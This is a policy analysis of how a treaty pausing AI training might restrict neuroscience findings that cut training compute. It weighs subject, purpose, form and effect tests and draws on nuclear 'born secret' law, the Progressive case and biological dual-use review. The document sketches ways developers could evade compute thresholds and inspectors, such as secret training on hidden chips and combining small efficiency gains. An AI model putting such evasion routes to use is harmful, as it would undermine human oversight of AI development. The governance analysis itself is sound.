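A definition could depend on a finding's subject, its author's purpose, its form of presentation or its measured effect on AI training. Article VIII already mixes subject, purpose and effect, so it helps to consider each separately.

A subject test might restrict any new finding about plasticity in the cortex, meaning how the connections there change. Almost anyone could apply this test. Researchers would know before starting an experiment whether its findings would be restricted, and a journal editor could usually decide from the abstract. But neuroscientists publish thousands of papers a year on plasticity, partly because it matters in stroke, epilepsy, addiction and chronic pain, and nearly all of this work is useless to an AI developer. The test would also miss architectural principles and learning in other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum.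 A mathematician who worked out the cortex's algorithm could avoid the restriction by publishing the algorithm without mentioning the cortex.

A purpose test would restrict findings from work meant to advance AI or build emulations. Funders could apply it most easily, because applicants state their aims before the work begins. But the test could restrict the wrong findings. FlyVision's developers set out to improve computer vision, so it would have stopped them from describing a network that was less accurate than ResNet18 on the standard benchmark, but a clinician who came across the cortex's learning rule while studying stroke could publish it freely. Authors would also soon learn to describe their aims differently to avoid the restriction.

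A laboratory's stated purpose is a better guide to what it is likely to find than to how dangerous a particular finding is. It could still be a good basis for deciding which laboratories to watch. A laboratory openly looking for the brain's core algorithm might have to submit all its papers, while one studying epilepsy would submit only those that raised a specific concern.

A form test would restrict equations and code but leave authors free to describe the biology in words. Clinicians could still read about a discovery, and software could do much of the checking. But a few words can convey a simple learning rule. "Change each connection in proportion to its input and to the gap between target and output" fully describes the error-driven rule introduced earlier, and a student or a current AI model could turn it into code in minutes. The test would also restrict harmless neuroscience, which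 often uses equations. The standard account of how a nerve impulse travels, for instance, has been a set of equations since 1952.

The form test would be more useful if the cortex's rule turned out to be complicated. Suppose the rule contained 50 constants, and each could take ten meaningfully different values. A developer couldn't try all 10⁵⁰ combinations one by one, so withholding the measured values would slow them down. It might not stop them, because automated tuning could find values that worked well in an AI system even if they differed from the brain's.

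An effect test would restrict any finding that reduced the computation needed to train an AI system by more than a set factor. It is the only one of the four that addresses the danger directly, and it would leave most neuroscience unrestricted. It is also the hardest to apply, because most neuroscientists and journal editors cannot tell how a finding would affect AI training. Judging that would require AI engineers with access to chips, many of whom work for the companies that the restriction is meant to keep the finding from.

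### Putting numbers on the effect test

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new learning rule cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of *k*, a run of *C* operations has an effective compute of *k* × *C*. A rule that cuts computation tenfold would give a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most the MIRI draft allows, an effective compute of 10²⁵.

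The table applies this to cuts of different sizes, assuming the saving is the same for small and large runs. The last two columns use a baseline in which 16 H100s take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations and progress is threefold a year. The 7.2-fold row uses the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

| Cut in computation | A run of 10²⁴ is worth | A run just under 10²² is worth almost | Time for 16 H100s to match an old-style run of 10²⁴ | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
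|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²² | 8 months | 1 year |
| 7.2-fold | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²² | 101 days | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 73 days | 2.1 years |
| 100-fold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 7.3 days | 4.2 years |

A discovery that cut the computation needed for training a hundredfold would make the draft's limits ineffective. A training run just under 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would match what a run at the ban threshold achieves with older methods. To keep the same margin of safety, the coalition would have to lower its threshold for monitoring chips from 16 H100s to 0.16. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the new threshold would be roughly one home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

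Smaller cuts in training compute matter most between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft has inspectors check that each run uses only approved methods. Inspectors doing their job would notice an unapproved learning rule, so a tenfold cut would mainly help someone training in secret on hidden chips. A control meant to guard against such cheating needs a low threshold. With a fourfold cut, a run at the 10²⁴ ban line would match one that now takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what DeepSeek-R1 took. A threefold cut would be a reasonable starting threshold, since it is below fourfold and equals about a year of ordinary progress.

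Any threshold would let through small improvements that add up. Suppose that ten separate findings each reduced the computation needed by a fifth, and that developers could combine them without losing any of the benefit. Each finding alone would make a run equivalent to one with only 1.25 times as much computation, far below the threshold. Together they would make it equivalent to one with about 9.3 times as much. Because the last of the ten might look no more important than the first, a reviewer would have to judge each finding in combination with those already published.

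Measuring the effect at full scale may also be illegal. Directly testing whether a new learning rule lets a training run of 10²⁴ operations match a conventional run of 10²⁵ requires doing both runs. Models trained before the pause could replace the conventional run, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations existed in 2025. But developers trained them on different data, so the comparison would be rough. The run with the new rule would also be difficult, because inspectors would allow only approved methods, which would not include a newly discovered rule.

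Engineers could instead test the rule on small runs and extrapolate. Suppose it cut the computation needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁹ operations, 3 at 10²⁰ and 4.5 at 10²¹. That factor grows by half with each tenfold increase in size, so it would be about 15 at 10²⁴. If the factors were 4, 3 and 2.25, they would shrink by a quarter each time, and at 10²⁴ the new rule would need slightly more computation than the old method. Real measurements would be noisier, and the trend might not continue over another thousandfold increase.

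The training limits allow small runs, but Article VIII's research ban has no minimum size. Improving a method for training general-purpose AI could be banned even if the work used a single chip, so the testers would need an exemption. The draft already lets its technical body test new AI models securely to update the training limits, and it keeps the details of the results secret by default. A similar power could cover new learning rules.

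### Six cases

The four tests can differ widely when applied to real findings. The first example concerns place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The hippocampus is important for memory. In 2017 a team led by Jeffrey Magee reported in *Science* that a place cell can begin firing at a spot after the animal passes through it once. A strong, prolonged electrical event in the neuron changes its connections with inputs active within a few seconds before or after the event. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers 40 centimetres in two seconds, so one event can link the neuron to a long stretch of the animal's path. Neuroscientists call this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. Hebbian learning, by contrast, needs nearly simultaneous activity and usually many repetitions.

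Nobody appears to have shown that this rule, which learns from a single experience, makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train. A reviewer might still worry about it because AI systems need so much data, but remembering a place after one visit is very different from learning a language from few examples, and current language models can already use a fact that appears once in a prompt. A subject test might give no clear answer, because anatomists count the hippocampus as cortex in a broad sense but not as neocortex, the layered sheet that people usually mean by "cortex". A form test would allow a description of the experiment but restrict Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass's simple mathematical model of the rule, published in 2025.

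The second finding is that different branches of one neuron in the cortex follow different learning rules. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama, of the University of California San Diego, reported it in *Science* in 2025 after tracking individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on the branches that reach towards the brain's surface grew stronger when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on branches near the cell body grew stronger when their activity coincided with the neuron's own firing. Blocking that firing reduced strengthening near the cell body but did not affect the upper branches.

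A subject test would have restricted this paper, but a purpose test probably would not have, because the team was studying how animals learn. The university's announcement did also mention possible uses in AI. The paper's effect on AI is unknown. An engineer who read it would learn that a neuron can use several rules at once, but would still have to invent equations for those rules and discover how the brain coordinates them across a network. The finding may well be part of the solution to the credit assignment problem, but is unlikely to improve AI training by itself.

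The other cases are a mouse connectome, a map of the circuits in the hypothalamus, an experiment that rules out one proposed learning rule for the cortex, and a new microscope. The table gives the likely result for all six, assuming a threefold threshold for the effect test.

| Finding | Subject: cortical plasticity | Purpose: AI or emulation | Form: equations and code | Effect: threefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
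| One-experience learning in the hippocampus | Unclear | Free | Model restricted, description free | Probably free |
| Different rules on different branches | Restricted | Probably free | Description free | Probably free |
| Mouse connectome | Free | Depends on the project | Unclear | Probably free |
| Map of hypothalamic circuits | Free | Restricted if done for AI safety | Description free | Free |
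| Negative result about a cortical rule | Restricted | Depends on the project | Description free | Free |
| New microscope | Free | Free unless built for emulation | Control software restricted | Free |

The purpose test works especially badly for research on the hypothalamus. Byrnes wants researchers to understand innate drives before they understand the cortex because he thinks this would make advanced AI safer. A rule against work meant to advance AI might stop someone who studied the hypothalamus for this reason from publishing, while a laboratory that mapped the same circuits to study obesity could publish everything.

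A connectome is hard to judge by its form because it is neither an equation nor a description in words. It doesn't affect training until somebody extracts a pattern from it and builds that pattern into a network. The results from fly wiring give little reason to expect a threefold saving. But nobody can withdraw a dataset once it is public, so a reviewer who approves a connectome's release also accepts whatever people later find in it.

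Negative results can shorten the search for the brain's learning rule, even though the rules they exclude would save no computation. Suppose a developer tests ten equally likely candidates for the cortex's learning rule in random order, and exactly one is right. Finding it would take 5.5 tests on average. One published negative result would reduce this to 5, which hardly matters, but nine would identify the right rule without any tests. A reviewer could therefore approve the early negative results without much thought, but would have to treat the ninth like the discovery itself.

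The microscope doesn't directly improve AI training, but over ten years it might matter more than any of the other five, because it could let hundreds of laboratories measure how connections change. None of the four tests handles this well, because each applies to one publication at a time. Restricting the instrument would also hurt emulation, which depends on better measurements, so a control on findings should probably exclude instruments.

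The effect test restricts none of the six. This is good for neuroscience and fits the evidence that most brain findings contribute little to AI. But the test might also allow a dangerous finding to be published because nobody had yet worked out how to use it.

The tests would work better together. Subject is easy to check, so it could determine which papers a reviewer sees. The expected effect could then determine which of those to restrict, and form could determine how much of a restricted paper to withhold. A finding might be restricted if it is a new result about how connections in a brain change with experience, or about how its circuits are arranged, and a qualified reviewer has specific reason to expect it to cut the computation needed to train general-purpose AI at least threefold. The definition could explicitly exempt instruments, raw maps and findings about innate drives.

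Under this definition, the hippocampus and motor cortex papers would go to a reviewer, who would probably clear both. The negative result would also go to a reviewer. The microscope and the two maps would need no review. If somebody later worked out a learning rule from the mouse connectome, the map's exemption would not cover the paper describing the rule. The phrase "specific reason to expect" is the definition's weak point, because it replaces a measurement with a judgement. A small-scale test could inform that judgement, but the reviewer would often have only the manuscript and knowledge of how AI systems learn.

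## Making findings secret from the moment of discovery: the atomic energy model

A laboratory may describe a finding in seminars, emails and a grant report before submitting it for review. US atomic energy law addresses this problem by making certain information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The doctrine, known as "born secret" or "born classified", applies only to nuclear information. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the research restrictions in the MIRI draft treaty.

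### How the law works

During the Second World War, the US Army kept everything about the atomic bomb project secret, including its existence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. An early draft of the act would have left basic science free and restricted only technical methods, but the senators working on it could not find a workable way to separate the two. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada also made them more cautious.

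They settled on a single category called Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) traces its history. The category covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb or reactor), or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data the Commission decided it could release without harming national defence.

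The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force, let private industry into nuclear power. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the act changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly, chiefly by adding the design of weapons. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives essentially the same definition today.

On the traditional reading of the Atomic Energy Act, if an engineer with no government ties works out a cheaper way to enrich uranium, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them. No official has to read or stamp them, or even know they exist. Quist points out that the Act lets the government remove information from the category but not add it.

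She may not share the method with people who lack authorisation. Anyone who works with the government's own Restricted Data needs a reason to see the particular data and a security clearance, which involves a background investigation. Since 1955, companies have been able to apply for access to data with civilian uses if they accept the government's security rules.

The main criminal offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Under the law in 1980, a person who passed it on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country could go to prison for life. A person who only had reason to believe that somebody would use it for either purpose could get ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction forbidding the engineer to disclose her method.

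The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to continuously review this data and release whatever they can "without undue risk". The 1946 Act was stricter, allowing release only if it would not harm defence at all.

The law has gaps. In 1980, Energy Department witnesses told the House committee that merely possessing Restricted Data was not a crime. The committee added that officials could not make private researchers submit their work for clearance. Quist, by contrast, thinks a discoverer without a clearance might not be allowed to keep her own results. The engineer's one clear duty is to send the department a full description of her invention within six months if she doesn't apply for a patent on it.

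Ordinary classification is much narrower. It rests on presidential orders, and information becomes secret only when an authorised official decides to classify it. The government must also own or control the information. President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a property interest in it. A private engineer who designed a better radar could therefore usually publish the design, unless a patent secrecy order or export law prevented it.

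The Energy Department has since moved nuclear secrecy somewhat closer to the ordinary system. The doctrine was meant to make information secret without an official act, but under a 1998 regulation, privately generated information counts as Restricted Data only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy personally decides so in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a privately developed process for separating isotopes with lasers.

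### Private research on centrifuges and laser fusion

Neither Act mentions private discoveries. This hardly mattered at first, because nearly everyone who produced Restricted Data worked for the government or under contract to it. The Attorney General advised in 1947 that Congress had probably meant to include private work. He suggested adding a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt, but Congress never added one.

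In 1960, several American companies proposed to work on the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Commission feared that centrifuges would let a country make bomb material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. But much of the recent progress had come from private companies in Western Europe, so the Commission didn't want to shut American firms out. In 1961 it extended its security rules to companies working on centrifuges, even those that didn't want any of its data. Later in the decade it asked four companies to stop their research, and according to Quist they all complied.

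From 1964, the Commission's staff also tried to write a general regulation for what they came to call Private Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted that the Act covered such data, because he thought Congress would have spelled out such a drastic step. A committee of New York lawyers called the proposal an unconstitutional restriction on speech. The Commission revised the regulation several times but never put it into force.

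The Commission therefore had no general rule in 1969 when KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted it about laser fusion, in which lasers compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. KMS was working on controlled fusion, but the research could also help somebody design a hydrogen bomb. The Commission instead used contracts that bound a company to secrecy without paying it.

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS's fusion subsidiary, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. The government kept the application secret until October 1974. The patent office then rejected it under the 1954 Act, which bars patents on inventions useful only in an atomic weapon. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner against the patent office, and in June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, an appeals court ruled that the pellets had other uses.

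### The Progressive case

Publishers had usually cooperated with the Commission. In 1950, *Scientific American* agreed to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, was the first publisher to refuse and be taken to court.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, wrote the article. He spent six months reading, interviewing officials and scientists, and visiting weapons plants and museums. Nobody accused him of using classified documents. The article described how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors hoped it would show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons without stopping other countries from building them.

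*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) is an inside account by four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory whom the magazine had asked to check a draft of the article. They found that the draft contained errors and gave none of the sizes or proportions a builder would need. They judged that only a large, technologically advanced country could use the article, and only after spending billions of dollars on development. One of them still worried that it might encourage a country to try. A graduate student who had also received a draft passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who sent it to the Energy Department.

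The department told the editors that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered a way to rewrite them. When the magazine declined, the government went to court and obtained a temporary order on 9 March 1979. On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard to obtain a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a newspaper but said that a government at war could stop the press from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971, the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice White did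 not rule out an injunction that Congress had expressly authorised within appropriate limits.

Warren thought the government had met this standard. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but believed it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime. He also held that the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covered publication, although the Act does not mention publication.

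Two parts of the reasoning matter for brain research. The government argued that public facts could become restricted when an author combined them in a revealing way, and Warren gave weight to Morland's skill in combining them. Zhang and Henderson also point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Warren seems to have inferred the editors' "reason to believe" from the harm the article might do, without separately examining what they had believed.

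The injunction failed because somebody else published much the same information. In August, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent it in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government got an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on 15 September, but *The Madison Press Connection* printed the letter the next day. The government dropped its case on 17 September, after keeping Morland's article out of print for half a year. DeVolpi and colleagues call this the longest prior restraint in US history.

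The lawsuit had also helped to confirm the secret. To persuade the court, the government released a sworn statement by Secretary of Defense Harold Brown saying that the article correctly described, in general, how a hydrogen bomb works. Before that, foreign readers could only have guessed whether the freelance writer's account was accurate.

An appeals court heard arguments four days before the government dropped the case, but never ruled. So no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret, or whether the Atomic Energy Act can support a prior restraint. Warren's opinion does not bind other courts. In a settlement in September 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the defendants were left with legal bills of about $250,000.

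The House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on the case but made no formal findings about Restricted Data, because the Justice Department had not yet sent it the newly released court documents. The committee was still critical, and warned that the Act might become "virtually unenforceable" without prosecutions. At the hearings, Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that the threat of the law was more useful to officials than the law itself, and the Energy Department's deputy general counsel replied that this might well be true. But the department insisted that the Act had worked and that born secrecy was still vital.

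### A version for brain research

Nobody has proposed a law of this kind for neuroscience. A close copy of the Atomic Energy Act would need roughly these provisions:

| Provision | Atomic energy law | Brain-research equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Category | All data on atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material and on using it for energy | All data on how connections in a brain change with experience, on circuit patterns that engineers could copy, and on using either to train AI |
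| Starting point | The moment the data exist | The same, "whatever the source or origin" |
| Access | Cleared people with a reason to see the data | The same |
| Offence | Passing data on with intent, or reason to believe, that it will injure the country or help a foreign one | Passing data on with intent, or reason to believe, that somebody will use it to get around the pause |
| Court orders | Injunctions, with no mention of publication | Injunctions that expressly cover publication |
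| Reporting | A description within six months of any useful invention without a patent application | A report within days of any sign that a finding would help to train AI |
| Release | When publication carries no undue risk | The same, with an exemption for everything already published |

The category of findings that are secret from the moment of discovery has to be defined by subject. The threefold test suggested earlier cannot apply at that point, because no reviewer has seen the finding and nobody knows its effect. The test could guide only the decision to release the finding.

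The exemption for published work would have to come before the restriction. Without it, a lecturer who explained Hebb's 1949 learning rule would be disclosing restricted data. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar problem in 1947, when it inherited hundreds of thousands of secret documents, and it took more than a year to release a substantial number of them.

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at a university laboratory is studying how mice relearn a movement after a stroke. She fits an equation to her recordings that predicts which connections in the cortex will change, and by how much. Under the law, the equation is restricted as soon as she writes it down, although she sees it as a result about stroke. She emails it to her supervisor and a collaborator in Germany, then presents it to her group. None of these people has a clearance. She has broken the access rules but probably committed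 no crime, because she has no reason to believe that anyone will use the equation to get around the pause.

A month later, a student builds the equation into a small artificial network, which learns a standard task from a tenth of the usual number of examples. Everyone who knows about the test now has reason to believe the equation matters. They must report it, stop discussing it with outsiders, take it off the shared server and withdraw their conference abstract. They must also ask the German collaborator to delete the email, though US law may give them no way to enforce the request. The student may have to leave the best result out of his thesis.

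The authority then decides whether to release the equation. If it followed the Energy Department's 1998 regulation, the authority's head would have to confirm the restriction in writing. If the head did so, the authors would risk prison by publishing, and a court could order a journal not to print the paper.

This model gives scientists a reason not to test their findings. Once the student ran the test, the group had legal duties and could no longer publish its result about stroke. A cautious university lawyer might therefore advise neuroscientists never to test their findings in artificial networks. Some dangerous findings would then be published as ordinary neuroscience, and an AI developer would run the test afterward. A workable law would have to protect laboratories that test a finding and report it promptly.

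### How far the analogy holds

The nuclear category was broad, but officials could draw clear lines within it. In 1948, the Commission freed from secrecy all research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or elements above atomic number 90. A chemist could check part of that rule against the periodic table. Officials could not draw a similar line in brain research, because a list of regions or cell types would not separate a dangerous learning rule from a harmless one. The restricted category would therefore have to include most work on how brains learn.

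The authority might be able to read every paper. If neuroscientists wrote 5,000 a year on the subject and a qualified reader could review ten a week, it would need about ten readers. But birth secrecy would also cover drafts, talks, emails and laboratory notebooks, and researchers produce far more of these than anyone could check, so officials would have to rely on scientists to stay silent until a paper was ready.

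A government can enforce secrecy more easily when it employs the researchers. Barely twenty officials had access to information from every part of the wartime bomb project, and through the 1950s the Commission controlled nearly all new Restricted Data through contracts and access agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Neuroscientists are much more dispersed. Their largest professional society has tens of thousands of members, in universities, hospitals and companies around the world. An authority could watch a few laboratories that were openly looking for the brain's core algorithm, but it would probably not be watching a laboratory that came across the algorithm while studying stroke.

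Much of the relevant brain science is also public already, whereas when Congress created Restricted Data, even basic physical properties of the heavy elements were still secret, so officials could decide what to release. If Byrnes is right that the missing piece is an idea rather than new data, the restricted finding could be a synthesis of published papers, as Morland's article largely was.

Such a synthesis is hard to prevent. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson argue that AI models may soon do the same, and suggest that governments might do better to control later steps instead of information. People would still have today's models during a pause. If one of these models worked out a cortical learning rule from public papers, the law would make its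 answer secret, but another user could still ask the model the same question.

A physical barrier also backs up nuclear secrecy. A reader of Morland's article still needed a large industry, plus plutonium or enriched uranium for the atomic bomb that sets off the hydrogen fuel. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on this barrier, because its inspectors track nuclear material and do not try to control what people know. AI chips would be the nearest equivalent during a pause, since someone who learned of a modestly better training rule would still need a substantial number of them.

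A much more efficient rule would weaken that barrier, which makes the gas centrifuge a closer comparison than the hydrogen bomb. The Commission feared the centrifuge because it could shrink an enrichment plant to a size that inspectors might miss, and a hundredfold cut in training computation would do the same to the facilities needed to train AI. But someone who understands a centrifuge still has to build precise machines and find uranium, while a programmer who knows a simple learning rule might need only an afternoon and a computer he already owns. Secrecy is therefore more valuable for brain findings than for most nuclear ones, but also much harder to maintain.

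The analogy is weakest on whether scientists can tell that a result is covered. Somebody designing a bomb knows what it is for, but laser fusion was less clear. The Commission did not classify its central ideas until 1972, two years after the government had made Brueckner's application secret. A neuroscientist could easily recognise that a result concerned learning, but usually could not tell whether it would help to train AI. The 1998 nuclear regulation helps by listing 14 areas that officials presume to be unclassified and six that they presume to be classified. A brain law could list the exemptions already suggested, such as instruments and raw maps, in the same way.

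### Whether to copy it

The main advantage of born secrecy is that it could cover private researchers whom ordinary classification would not, such as a mathematician who worked out the cortex's algorithm at home or a company that paid for its own experiments. It would also make secrecy the default before anyone had posted a preprint.

The nuclear record also suggests that most people comply without resisting. *Scientific American* and the four centrifuge companies did as the Commission asked, and Quist knows of only one lawsuit against a private party who refused. Even the failed injunction delayed publication by about six months. That would be roughly a third of the shorter pause in Gan's worked example, but a tiny fraction of a pause lasting decades.

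Scher and colleagues use the precedent cautiously, acknowledging that the courts have never settled whether born secrecy is constitutional when private people create the information. They conclude that a standing body must therefore decide day to day what the restriction covers. Under their draft treaty, each country would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers working near the boundary of the restriction and gave them a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Such an agency would help the stroke laboratory much more than a criminal statute would.

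Secrecy slowed the field it was meant to protect. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, told Congress in 1957 that classified reactor technology had produced relatively few patentable ideas, partly because so few people were allowed to know its problems. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified that nobody outside the office that released data knew for certain what was still secret, so outsiders dared to publish only stale information. Both men had an interest in looser rules, but Congress had already conceded part of their case when it opened reactor data to industry in 1954.

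A US court might well strike down a similar law for brain discoveries. Any harm from publishing a learning rule would be irreparable, but it would not be direct or immediate. A developer would have to read the paper, build the rule into a program, find enough chips, evade the inspectors and train a dangerous system. The government would have to argue that its inspections were good enough to justify a pause but could not stop developers from using one published equation. Warren accepted a long chain of events in 1979, but he was weighing the risk of nuclear war. An express statute would answer one of Justice White's concerns, though a category that included most research on learning would hardly be "appropriately limited". A treaty would not help, because it cannot override the First Amendment.

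In the *Progressive* case, the government sued a known publisher over a single article, and the information still came out through a newspaper that officials were not watching. A learning rule would be shorter than Morland's article and easier to post anonymously. If the government sued to suppress it, every AI developer would also learn that the rule probably worked.

Copying the whole Act would therefore be a mistake, but a narrower law could keep some of its advantages. It could cover private discoverers explicitly and require them to report a finding only once they had specific evidence, such as the student's test, that it would make AI much cheaper to train. The report would trigger a short automatic hold on publication. To keep the finding secret after that, a senior official would have to issue a written order by a fixed deadline, perhaps 60 days, and defend it in court if the authors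 objected. Without an order by the deadline, the authors could publish. The hold would still be a prior restraint, but a much smaller one than making every new result about learning secret from the moment of discovery.

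## Reviewing papers case by case: the model from biology

An official with 60 days to confirm or lift a hold on a brain finding would need somebody to judge the finding. Biologists have a procedure for this called dual-use review, a case-by-case assessment of legitimate research that somebody could also use to cause serious harm. It developed around research on dangerous germs and usually takes place before a project begins. But in its best-known case, over two bird flu papers in 2011, the work was already finished.

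### How the review works

At first, under the US policies of 2012 and 2014, a project needed review only if it used any of 15 listed agents, such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and experts could reasonably expect it to produce any of seven effects. These included making the agent more harmful, helping it spread and making it resist a vaccine or drug. A study that simply grew anthrax met only the first condition, and one that made a common cold virus more contagious met only the second, so neither needed review.

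The lead scientist makes the first assessment. If she thinks the project may qualify, a committee at her university weighs its risks against its benefits. She and the committee then write a risk-mitigation plan and send it to the funder. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had to approve the plan before the work could begin or continue.

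A plan can change the experiment, for example by substituting a weakened strain. It can also restrict who enters the laboratory, or require the scientist to warn a journal before she submits a paper. The funder can withdraw her grant if she breaks the plan, but the review does not make it a crime to publish.

### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The 2012 policy covered research that the government funded or carried out. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), it was meant to reduce risks and collect information for a better policy later. The 2014 policy gave universities a role in the process, including the committees. That October, the government also stopped funding some experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and sent such projects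 to a health department panel instead.

In May 2024 the government merged these rules into one policy with a much longer list of agents. Universities spent a year preparing for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

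The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) drops the list of agents but keeps seven effects very similar to the old ones. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work with any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of these effects and could seriously harm society. If a project only has the potential to do so, a single independent review body must first advise the funder that the project falls outside the ban. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

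At the end of 2026, this policy has replaced all the earlier ones, but much of the system for carrying it out is still missing. Baer (2026) calculated the deadlines in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*: 18 October for the review body, 17 November for the funders' guidance and 16 January 2027 for the university committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still described NIH's guidance as pending. Until NIH issues it, every project already flagged as potentially dangerous stays on hold under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

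Some of those holds look like false alarms. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, counts 40 projects paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter control of risky pathogen research, as worried that the new policy could prove too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

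The change from a list to a set of effects is the part most relevant to brain research, where a control would also have to depend on effects. Without a list, scientists and officials must predict what an experiment will do, and cautious ones will flag too much, as the tuberculosis projects show. Under the policy, an experiment has "the potential" for an effect if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experiments where the effect is technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. A brain-research control could use the same standard to explain "specific reason to expect".

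The policy also requires anyone who applies for federal money for life sciences research to state in writing whether the project might be dangerous. The definition of life sciences covers all of biology, so a neuroscientist studying mouse cortex will have to fill in the form and answer no. Adding a question about learning rules would be easy. But purely computational research is mostly exempt, so a theorist working from published data might not have to fill in the form.

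The policy is much weaker on publication. It suggests that journals consider their own procedures for risky manuscripts and that editors could review such manuscripts more strictly. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the federal preparedness agency ASPR, adds that the policy is not intended to impede researchers from publishing. US biology therefore has a detailed system for deciding which experiments to fund but hardly any for deciding which results to publish.

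### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between people, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two teams with NIH funding tried to find out using ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

At Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's team put three mutations into an H5N1 virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. By the end it could travel through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages. The airborne viruses had only five mutations in common. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave the 2009 pandemic flu virus a surface protein from H5N1 with four mutations, and this hybrid also spread through the air.

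Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Science* was considering his paper, and *Nature* was considering Kawaoka's. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine both. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments, a restriction it had never recommended before.

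The board could only advise. The editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the missing details to flu researchers and health officials who needed them, but it never did. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and then keep hundreds of readers from passing on a list of five mutations.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers said they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss it, but the moratorium lasted a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

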